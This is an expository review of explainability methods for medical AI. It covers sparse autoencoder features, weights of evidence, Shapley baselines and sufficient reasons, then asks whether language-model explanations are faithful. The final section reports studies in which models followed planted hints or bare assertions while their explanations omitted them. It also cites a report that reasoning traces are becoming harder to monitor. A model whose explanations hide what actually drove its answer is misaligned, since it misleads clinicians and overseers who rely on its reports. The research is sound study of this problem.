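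The network that assigns the Gleason patterns takes all 2,048 features as input, so the named ones might not have affected its assignments. To check, Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features for each pattern to zero and counted how many areas the network still assigned to that pattern.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% |
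| 4 | 34 | −48.7% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% |

As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched for size and activity, on a subset of the slides. No random set reduced a pattern by more than 15%. These results are much stronger evidence than a heat map that looks right, because they show that most pattern 3 and pattern 5 decisions depended on the named findings. They don't show that the named findings were enough, since the network may also have needed some unnamed features.

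The result for pattern 4 is less reassuring. About half of the pattern 4 areas remained, so the network must have had other evidence for them. The unnamed features resemble a leak in a concept bottleneck, but here the designers included them deliberately and measured how much information passed through them.

Some features' names were also imprecise. Only one of the five features named after comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands) was more strongly associated with it than with any other finding. When the researchers repeated the training, the AUC of the comedonecrosis map varied from 0.719 to 0.860, while the AUCs of the other five maps hardly changed.

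In radiology, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that ten sparse features could recover up to 87.8% of the performance of a model's full representation. The researchers also retrieved images by matching verbal descriptions to features. A retrieval system built this way could show how two images are similar, which ordinary retrieval can't.

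Wesp and colleagues used a large language model to name the features. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) used another AI model to name features from chest X-rays. Naming features this way saves experts a great deal of time, but the names need checking. If most of the images that activate a feature show pneumonia and come from one hospital, an AI model could easily name the feature after the pneumonia even if the feature detects the hospital.

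Genomic models raise the same issue. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) found features for binding motifs, short stretches of DNA to which regulatory proteins attach. But *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* cautions that single features often capture a fragment of a biological concept or a mixture of several, and that the evidence for their meaning is usually indirect. The paper on *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes a sparse autoencoder, describes this tool as an initial step and not a fully validated discovery tool.

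There is still little evidence of how clinicians interpret these features. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) mentions a project in which pathologists interpreted the sparse features of a pathology model called Virchow2 and used them to audit and steer it. That work requires specialists with time to spare, and it differs from reading a list of features alongside a patient's biopsy. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared their maps with pathologists' outlines, which tests the maps' accuracy but not their usefulness.

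### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

| Study | Task and measure | More readable model | Black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koh and colleagues | Knee arthritis, typical error in grades (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Koh and colleagues | Bird species, error rate (lower is better) | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Mittmann and colleagues | Gleason patterns, Dice score | 0.713 | 0.691 |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Gleason patterns, Dice score | 0.728 | 0.742 |
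| Zheng and colleagues | Melanoma, accuracy | 92.79% | 94.26% |
| Thrun and colleagues | Lymphoma type, correlation with the true diagnosis | 81.8% | 83% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. Some of the comparisons are rough, and the lymphoma one needs particular care. Thrun and colleagues emphasise FlowXAI's 85.1%, which excludes the roughly one in ten samples it labelled "challenging". The neural network's 83% covers all its test samples, so FlowXAI's 81.8% is the fairer comparison. FlowXAI's main advantage may be that it needs less data. It reached 87% on the half of cases it labelled "confident" after training on only 512 samples, whereas the neural network trained on 18,274.

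Zafeiriou and colleagues made one of the cleanest comparisons, because their two networks differed only in whether they took the sparse features or the original numbers as input. The sparse version was slightly worse on slides from the dataset used for training but better on slides from another hospital, where it had Dice scores of 0.658 against 0.623 for pattern 4 and 0.507 against 0.439 for pattern 5. Perhaps the autoencoder had discarded some details peculiar to the original hospital.

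The table probably understates how much accuracy a readable model would lose in breast screening. Doctors define arthritis grades and Gleason patterns by visible findings, so a model that works through those findings has nearly all the information required. A mammography model has to predict what a biopsy will show or whether a woman will be diagnosed with cancer within a few years, and no list of findings defines either outcome. If early cancers leave traces that radiologists have never named, a strict bottleneck would discard those traces.

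## How is evidence weighed, and when do the reasons fix the prediction?

A model may list the findings it used without showing how much each one counted. The list "spiky outline, calcifications, unchanged for two years" contains two warning signs and one reassuring sign, and it could accompany a probability of 3% or 50%. An explanation can add this information by giving each finding a weight, or by identifying a set of findings that would have produced the same output whatever the rest of the record contained.

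### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a woman has a breast mass, and her chance of cancer is 1% before anyone considers what the mass looks like. The mass has a spiky outline, contains calcifications and has not changed for two years. The model has two likelihood ratios for each finding.

| Finding | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spiky outline | 20 | 0.5 |
| Calcifications | 4 | 0.8 |
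| Unchanged for two years | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Together, the two ratios in the outline row imply that about 51% of cancers and 2.6% of other masses are spiky, so a non-spiky outline is half as common in cancers as in other masses.

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With weights, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log odds after = log odds before + weight of outline + weight of calcifications + weight of stability

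−1.82 = −4.60 + 3.00 + 1.39 − 1.61

The final figure corresponds to odds of 16 to 99, or a probability of 13.9% (16/115). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by the ratios, as in the earlier examples, gives the same answer (20 × 4 × 0.2 = 16). Logarithms let a display show the weights as bars, so that ratios that cancel out, such as 4 and ¼, have bars of the same length in opposite directions.

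The statistician I. J. Good did most to popularise the idea. He had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, where Turing measured such weights in "decibans" (the spiky outline would score 13). Good's 1985 survey, *Weight of Evidence*, called the topic "almost as important as that of probability itself". Good also showed that, up to a constant factor, weight of evidence is the only measure that meets three conditions. It must depend only on how probable the evidence is with and without the disease, be all that someone needs to update the prior probability, and add up over separate pieces of evidence.

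The ratios in the table are invented, but researchers do measure real ones. Almeida, Gomes and colleagues set out to determine likelihood ratios for the standard terms radiologists use to describe suspicious lesions on breast MRI (*Predictive performance of BI-RADS magnetic resonance imaging descriptors*, 2016).

### Why correlated findings cannot simply be added

The sum above is correct only if the findings are independent both among women with cancer and among women without it. A model that assumes this is called a naive Bayes classifier, and the assumption is often false.

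Suppose benign masses with a spiky outline often contain calcifications too. Among masses with that outline, calcifications might then be only 1.5 times as common in cancers as in benign masses, instead of 4 times. The product is then 20 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 6, and the probability is 6/105, or 5.7%. The naive model's estimate of the woman's risk was more than double this because it counted some of the same evidence twice.

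The error can be far worse. If the spiky outline were the only finding, this woman's risk would be 17%. If the record also listed an "irregular edge", and this was just another name for the spiky outline, a naive model would multiply the odds by 20 again and give a risk of 80%.

Making each weight conditional on the findings already counted corrects the total, but each finding's share then depends on the order. The outline and calcifications together have a ratio of 30. If the outline is counted first, it has a ratio of 20 and the calcifications have 1.5. If the calcifications are counted first, they have a ratio of 4 and the outline has 7.5. A doctor who asks how much the calcifications counted could get either 1.5 or 4, and both would be correct.

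A hospital can detect double counting without knowing which findings overlap. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) explains when a ratio computed by a model can be treated as evidence. The test treats the model's output as a finding in its own right. A computed ratio of 16 should be 16 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. In the correlated case it would be only 6 times as common, so the model would fail. This is calibration again, applied to the evidence instead of the final probability. Because the ratio doesn't include the prior, a hospital whose patients have a different rate of cancer could substitute its own prior and keep the ratios, provided the findings are as common within each group there.

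### Evidence for one diagnosis over another

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses. So far these have been "cancer" and "no cancer", but a doctor often wants to know why the diagnosis is one disease rather than another. A radial scar, for example, is a benign lesion that can look spiky on a mammogram. If 90% of radial scars looked spiky (another invented figure), compared with 51% of cancers, the ratio for cancer against radial scar would be 0.57. A spiky outline would then slightly favour a radial scar over cancer, even though it strongly favours cancer over benign masses in general.

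In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues drew on work in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. They built an explanation method around these contrasts. Their example is "A fever is more consistent with the flu than with a cold." They also concluded that a good explanation should rule out every alternative, come in small steps, use quantities people understand, and leave out anything unimportant.

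For a model with many possible diagnoses, the method works by elimination. It might first show the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases, then for flu over other viral diseases. If the diagnoses have no natural grouping, it looks for a split that the evidence supports well and that removes about half of those remaining, so narrowing 1,000 diagnoses to one would take about ten steps. The method can also combine related inputs, so that a doctor sees one weight for a group of symptoms instead of dozens of small ones.

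A naive Bayes classifier already contains the ratios, but most black boxes do not. For those, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model that estimates how common each input is among the cases the black box assigns to each class. They fit it to the black box's predictions, not the true diagnoses, so the weights describe how each input bears on the black box's prediction. This makes the explanation faithful to the black box, but a doctor could easily misread the weights as facts about the disease. The estimates were accurate in a very favourable test, where both models were naive Bayes classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that the method is currently of limited use for images because the necessary probabilities are hard to estimate.

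In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues explained why a naive Bayes model had classified a breast tissue sample as malignant. The prior odds and cell size counted slightly against cancer, but the cells' concavity and compactness counted very strongly for it. They argue that explanations should always show the prior separately from the evidence, because people are bad at combining the two.

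The 2021 user study supports that last point. Ten machine learning practitioners took a tutorial and used the method to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They could still answer the questions for which the prior mattered, perhaps because the display combined it with the evidence for them. Two participants gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative input value. Seven accurately answered questions about why the model had rejected certain categories. One participant described the step-by-step explanations as a "story of how the prediction was made".

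The study had no comparison group and no clinicians, so it can't show whether weights of evidence improve diagnoses. But if professional model builders have trouble with priors, doctors probably will too. The tutorial included a scale on which any ratio between 10 and 100 counts as "strong" evidence. The ratio of 16 in the invented case therefore counts as strong evidence of cancer, even though the woman has an 86% chance of not having it.

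### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Many explanation tools, including the popular SHAP, use Shapley values instead. Lloyd Shapley proposed these in game theory as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this patient and its output for some reference, called the baseline.

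With three yes-or-no findings, the naive model can only ever see eight kinds of patient.

| Outline | Calcifications | Unchanged for two years | Product of ratios | Probability of cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiky | Yes | No | 120 | 54.8% |
| Spiky | No | No | 24 | 19.5% |
| Spiky | Yes | Yes (this patient) | 16 | 13.9% |
| Spiky | No | Yes | 3.2 | 3.1% |
| Not spiky | Yes | No | 3 | 2.9% |
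| Not spiky | No | No | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Not spiky | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| Not spiky | No | Yes | 0.08 | 0.1% |

Take as the baseline a woman with none of the three findings, whose probability is 0.6%. There are 13.3 percentage points to divide. Now turn her into the actual patient one finding at a time. If the outline changes first, then the calcifications, then the stability, the probability goes from 0.6% to 19.5%, 54.8% and 13.9%, so the calcifications get credit for 35.3 points. In the reverse order it goes from 0.6% to 0.1%, 0.4% and 13.9%, and the calcifications get only 0.3. The Shapley value of a finding is its average credit over all possible orders, of which there are six here. As a formula,

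φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. A doctor might reasonably prefer to compare this patient with a typical harmless mass, which has no spiky outline or calcifications and has been stable for two years.

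| Baseline | Outline | Calcifications | Stability | Total to divide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three findings (0.6%) | +20.0 | +10.3 | −17.0 | 13.3 |
| Stable mass, no other findings (0.1%) | +8.3 | +5.6 | 0 | 13.8 |

*(Credits in percentage points; totals may differ slightly because of rounding.)*

The two years without change in the woman's mass lowered her risk by 17 points or made no difference, depending on the baseline patient she is compared with. Neither answer is a mistake. When the baseline patient's mass is also stable, stability can't explain any difference between the two patients' risks.

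The choice of baseline can also reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. If a model's predicted risk rises with age, being 60 raises a patient's risk relative to a baseline age of 40 and lowers it relative to a baseline age of 70. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a similar finding for integrated gradients, a related method for neural networks. Replacing a baseline of zeros with one of average values could change the sign for most features, even with the same model and input. Tables of patient data rarely have a neutral reference point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes, so there is no obvious way to choose a baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) acknowledges that the choice can be somewhat arbitrary.

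*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that this is a fault only if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present one set of values as the correct one. That seems right, but it means that whoever designs a display with a bar labelled "stability: −17" should also show the doctor which patient the model is comparing this one with.

Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that no other method satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reply that there are many ways to apply Shapley values to a model, and that their results differ so much that the theorem does not single out one of them. Some versions fill in a missing feature with values that are likely given the known features, rather than with a fixed baseline, so they can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose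 surgical ink tends to accompany melanoma in the data, but the model ignores ink. Such a method could still list ink among the reasons for a prediction, and an auditor would then look for a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

Weights of evidence and Shapley values can differ even for a simple additive model. On the log-odds scale, the spiky outline has a weight of evidence of 3.0, the logarithm of 20, which measures the change from not knowing the outline to knowing that it is spiky. Its Shapley value against the first baseline is 3.7, the logarithm of 40, because the baseline outline is non-spiky, and changing it to a spiky one replaces a ratio of 0.5 with a ratio of 20.

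### When a few findings are enough

Both methods spread credit over all the findings. A clinician may want something more definite, namely which findings were enough to trigger the alert.

Suppose the model flags any woman whose probability is 2% or more. The lowest probability among the table's four rows with a spiky outline is 3.1%, so the outline alone guarantees a flag, whatever the calcifications and stability. At a threshold of 10%, the outline alone is no longer enough, because a woman with a stable spiky mass and no calcifications has a probability of only 3.1%. The outline and the calcifications together are enough, because the lowest probability with both is the patient's own, 13.9%.

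Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the formal definition. Let f be the model's decision and x the patient's features. A set S of features is sufficient if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z

where the notation on the left means a patient who has x's values for the features in S and z's values for everything else. The set of all features trivially meets this condition, so the interesting sets are small. Researchers distinguish sets that would stop being sufficient if they lost any feature from sets that have the fewest features of all. A set with the fewest features can't lose any, but a set that can't lose any may still be larger than another one.

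Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced such reasons for naive Bayes and related models under the name "prime-implicant explanations". (Other papers call them abductive explanations.) One of their examples is a model that admits students to a university on the basis of four features. A student who has work experience, is applying for the first time, has passed the entrance exam and has good grades gets in, and there are three separate sufficient reasons for it:

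- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and the exam
- a first application, the exam and good grades

None of the three is the only reason. If the university gave the student only the first reason, the student might wrongly conclude that the exam had been a waste of time. The exam would have mattered a great deal if the student's grades had been poor.

A single prediction can have a very large number of sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, listed the sufficient reasons for 94,174 predictions from 37 datasets, stopping at a million for any one prediction. The average was more than 29,000 per prediction. They suggest using such a list to count how often each feature appears in it.

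The reasons can also be long. Shih and colleagues trained a model to identify a US congressman's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, even the shortest sufficient reasons contained nine votes. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) acknowledges the criticism that reasons may become too large to understand when a model has many features. This is partly because "every possible z" can include patients who could not exist, such as a woman whose mass has been stable for two years but was first noticed last month.

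One response is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method, usable on any black-box model, that searches for a short rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. In their user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none. The rules that Brown and colleagues showed to nurses and physicians gave the same sort of guarantee.

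In the invented case, the ratios imply that 69% of women with a spiky outline would be above the 10% threshold, so the outline would be a reason with 69% reliability. That is too low for most purposes. The figure also depends on how common the other findings are, so it would change from one hospital to another. This dependence is another form of the baseline problem, and only the strict definition avoids it.

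### What would have changed the output

Without the spiky outline, and with everything else the same, this patient's probability would have been 0.4%. She would not have been above either threshold. This is the counterfactual explanation, and it also has a formal version. Bassan and colleagues call a set S contrastive if changing only the features in S can change the decision:

f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for some z

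When the aim is to change as few features as possible, finding a counterfactual explanation is the same as finding a smallest contrastive set.

At the 2% threshold, the outline is the only finding that could have reversed the flag if it alone had been different. At 10%, a change in the calcifications alone could also have reversed it, since without them the probability would be 3.1%. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive set, because otherwise the decision could be reversed without changing any feature in the reason. The sufficient reason at 10% must therefore contain both the outline and the calcifications.

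Stability is in neither kind of set. It lowered the woman's risk, so a change in it could only have made the flag more secure. Yet its Shapley value of −17.0 was larger in magnitude than the calcifications' 10.3. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes results like this as misleading, because a feature that appears in no sufficient reason can outrank one that does. "Refutation" seems too strong, because stability did have a large effect on the probability, though it had none on the decision. A doctor might want to know either fact, but it would be a mistake to use one number for both.

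A counterfactual explanation describes a different input to the model, not a treatment, and smoothing the edge of this woman's mass would not help her. The explanation also holds the other findings fixed, though a mass with a different outline might well have had different calcifications.

### What it costs to find a reason

For a naive Bayes model, finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy. Marques-Silva and colleagues start from the combination of findings least favourable to the decision and restore the patient's actual findings one at a time, beginning with the one that makes the most difference.

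In the invented case, the least favourable combination has a product of 0.08. Reaching a probability of 2% requires a product of about 2.02. Restoring the spiky outline replaces a ratio of 0.5 with 20, which raises the product to 3.2, so the search stops. Reaching 10% requires a product of 11, so the method also restores the calcifications, which raises the product to 16. The method never considers stability, because the patient already has the less favourable value. On the researchers' computer, finding one reason took well under a thousandth of a second. An anchor took 1.55 seconds on average, and SHAP took about 100 seconds.

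Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder for other models. Bassan and colleagues review results showing that it is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. Decision trees are still readable. The answers along a patient's path through the flowchart are always a sufficient reason, and software can quickly remove the unnecessary ones, though a shorter reason may still exist.

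For neural networks, finding the smallest reason is even harder. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that several kinds of explanation for image classifiers are intractable to compute, so it uses approximations. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that the difficulty of computing counterfactuals also varies greatly with the model and is still unknown in many cases.

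Accepting a high probability instead of certainty can make the search harder, because adding a finding may make a reason less reliable. Among all women with a spiky outline, 69% are above the 10% threshold. Among those who also have the two years of stability, only about 7% are, since they would also need calcifications to exceed it. A program that removes findings one at a time therefore can't stop when no single removal leaves a reliable enough reason, because removing two at once might.

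Bassan and colleagues prove that this difficulty disappears when a reason covers the model as a whole rather than one prediction. Such a reason is a set of features that is enough to fix the model's decisions with a given average probability. For a fixed collection of patients, a program can find such a set efficiently even for a neural network, although it may not be the smallest one. A hospital auditing a model may therefore find it easier to work out which features the model generally depends on than to give a guaranteed minimal reason for one woman's recall.

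### A guarantee about the model, not the patient

A sufficient reason guarantees only the model's output. The outline guarantees that this woman's predicted risk is above the 2% threshold, but even if the 13.9% estimate is perfectly calibrated, about 86 in 100 women like her don't have cancer.

If the findings are correlated in the way described earlier, her real risk is 5.7%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the model should not have flagged her. The outline and the calcifications are still a sufficient reason for the flag, because the naive model will compute a risk of at least 13.9% for anyone who has both. A sufficient reason can therefore be logically valid even when the decision it explains is wrong. Similarly, "has asthma" could have been part of a valid sufficient reason for sending a pneumonia patient home.

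The guarantee is still useful for ruling things out. Suppose the model had a fourth input, the make of the scanner, and the spiky outline was still sufficient at 2%. An auditor would know that the make of the scanner could not have changed this woman's flag, which no heat map could establish. But the guarantee covers only the step from findings to decision. If a neural network supplied the finding "spiky outline", and it detects spikes more readily in images from one manufacturer's scanners, the make of the scanner could still have determined whether she was flagged.

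## Do written explanations from language models report the real reasons?

Weights and sufficient reasons are precise, but few doctors would choose to read them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain in a paragraph of ordinary medical English why a patient probably has a particular disease. Whether that paragraph describes what actually produced the diagnosis depends partly on which model made the diagnosis.

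### Explaining its own answer or another model's

Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, used GPT-3.5 to explain diagnoses made by patients' doctors or by a separate classifier. GPT-3.5 received only the patient's complaints and the diagnosis, and was told to explain why they matched. It had no access to the classifier's calculation or the doctors' reasoning, so its explanations could match the real reasons only by luck. The researchers suspect that the doctors had used information beyond the complaints, but GPT-3.5 justified their diagnoses from the complaints alone.

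The text was persuasive anyway. Three other doctors each accepted between 19 and 41 more diagnoses, out of about 475, when they came with an explanation. (They always saw the explained version first, which may have contributed.)

Giving the language model the real reasons would help. For example, if it received the weights of evidence from the invented breast-mass model, it could write that the spiky outline counted most towards cancer and that two years without change counted against it. Anyone could then compare that sentence with the weights.

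It is less clear whether a language model's explanation of its own diagnosis gives the real reasons. The model generates text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so an explanation written before the answer can affect the answer. Researchers call such an explanation a chain of thought. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before the response that the user sees.

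A language model does a great deal of calculation that never appears in the text it writes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of about that size, but its explanation described only the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

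Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can leave out internal steps, but not a factor that causally affected the answer. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the chain of thought being faithful.

### Testing with hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

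Barez and colleagues summarise an influential early test, which Turpin and co-authors ran in 2023. The prompts included example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions where it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. In 2025, Chen and co-authors tested reasoning models by inserting an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

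*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tests with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models were ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The position of the options now barely affected their answers, but an explicit hint still did. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' almost never did. Mentioning the hint did not make Claude any better at resisting it.

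Mistaken diagnoses turn up in patients' records, and staff can copy one from note to note until it looks like established history. A line reading "Hint: The correct answer is option B" is unlikely to appear there, and a model might reasonably treat it as an instruction. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested something closer to a mistaken diagnosis on 8,627 medical questions. They added either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they checked whether the models' text mentioned the addition.

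| Model | Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Responses mentioning the evidence | Responses mentioning the assertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion contained no medical content, yet it misled every model more often than the invented evidence did, and the models' responses mentioned it less. When a response doesn't mention the assertion, the model may have ignored it, so the last column alone doesn't prove that the explanations were unfaithful. But 61% of the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention the assertion chose the asserted option, which is about 53% of all its responses to the assertion (0.87 × 0.61). Attributing the assertion to the patient instead of an authority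 cut its effect on GPT-5.4 from 71 percentage points to 4.

The reasoning traces revealed much more than the responses. The two open models' traces mentioned the added text in 81% to 98% of cases. A second language model, told what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted decisions by reading an open model's trace, with 5% false alarms. It caught at most 32% from the responses alone. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so a clinician who uses one of them usually has only the response.

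Even a full trace can leave out the cause of an answer, so that a doctor reading it sees only medical considerations. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong option without mentioning the added text. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the addition, and had the model finish it 30 times. The model often still reached the wrong option, which means that the added text had already slanted the written reasoning. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the added text was invented evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

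Reasoning traces may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful explanations are. An explanation that omits a hint may still correctly report other factors that mattered, but if the hint reversed the diagnosis, few omissions seem more important.

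### Removing a detail that the explanation cites

Researchers can also remove or change something the explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with six models and 150 exam questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the jaw and palate details from the question, but changed when they deleted the heart defect.

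Across all models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Bolla and colleagues conclude that most of the cited concepts had not driven the answers. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the passages that their models had quoted as reasons, the answer changed about 10% of the time.

These figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hint tests, because several findings often support the same diagnosis and removing one may not change it. In the breast-mass example, the calcifications raised the risk, but the spiky outline alone was enough for a flag at the 2% threshold, so a removal test would wrongly count the calcifications as unused. Cited concepts mattered less often in correct answers (21.2%) than in incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect shortcuts, but the reason may be that a correct diagnosis has several findings in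 its favour.

The test can also make a concept seem to matter when it didn't. Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question without changing the medical facts. By my calculation from their results, rewording alone changed an average of about 22% of answers, almost as many as removing a cited concept did. In the newborn's case, one of three rewordings produced a different diagnosis. Some of the answer changes seen after removing a concept were therefore probably noise.

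### An argument can be good without being the cause

An unfaithful explanation can still contain a sound argument. Suppose a language model reads a woman's record and suggests that she is anaemic because her stomach is bleeding. Its explanation cites her low haemoglobin and iron stores and her daily ibuprofen, which can cause stomach bleeding. Her doctor can check the test results and the prescription in the record and look up the side effect. If these are right, the doctor has a good reason to investigate, even if the model's answer came from the line "known stomach ulcer" in an old note that belongs to another patient.

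A doctor can treat a written explanation as an argument and check its claims about the patient and about medicine against the record and the literature. Those sources can't confirm whether the explanation also reports what caused the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) likewise treats an explanation's usefulness as separate from its faithfulness.

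Checking an argument has limits too. Suppose the record also mentions heavy periods, a common cause of low iron, and the explanation leaves them out. Every sentence in the explanation would pass the doctor's check, but the conclusion could still be wrong. The doctor also can't check a claim such as "the overall picture strongly favours bleeding", because it gives no specific finding or source.

Readers also miss errors that they could have caught. In Umerenkov and colleagues' study, at least one of the three doctors found a fault in 30% of the explanations for diagnoses that all three accepted, but at least two found a fault in only 5%. Many of the faults that only one doctor noticed were real, including symptoms that the patient had never reported, which the other doctors could have caught by comparing the explanation with the patient's complaints. People may not check at all. *When Reasoning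 looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source.

A fluent explanation can keep people's trust without giving them anything to check. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that explanations designed to persuade kept users' trust even when the AI's output was wrong. The most persuasive ones typically combined authoritative evidence with a neutral tone. Medical writing usually has the same features, so clinicians can't use them to judge the quality of an explanation.

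### Does visible reasoning make people defer?

Lack and colleagues argue that because a chain of thought looks like an expert's deliberation, readers who already think of AI as superior may let it replace their own weighing of the evidence. They cite a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They want developers and trainers to discourage people from asking models for reasons. However, their argument is conceptual, and they don't test whether seeing a model's reasoning makes readers rely less on their own judgment.

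*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment outside medicine. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates were given science and maths problems that were mostly too hard for them, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to judge which.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
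| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw the trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Participants who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, perhaps because they saw objections that a one-sided argument omits. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be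 due to chance.

Participants were also poor judges of faithfulness. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. A different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not have been the reasoning behind DeepSeek-R1's answer.

Deference may also do harm that right-or-wrong judgements don't measure. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people who see an AI's reasoning use less of what only they know. That would be a serious loss in a clinic, where the doctor has often seen or heard something that isn't in the record.

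### What a clinician can infer

A clinician can use a model's written explanation as a list of claims to check. If the claims are true and support the diagnosis, they are reasons for it, whether or not the model relied on them. A mention of a dubious source, such as an old note, is a useful warning, but the clinician can't conclude from its absence that the model ignored the source. Nor can they assume that the model would have answered differently without the findings it cites, or that it will give the same findings the same weight for the next patient.

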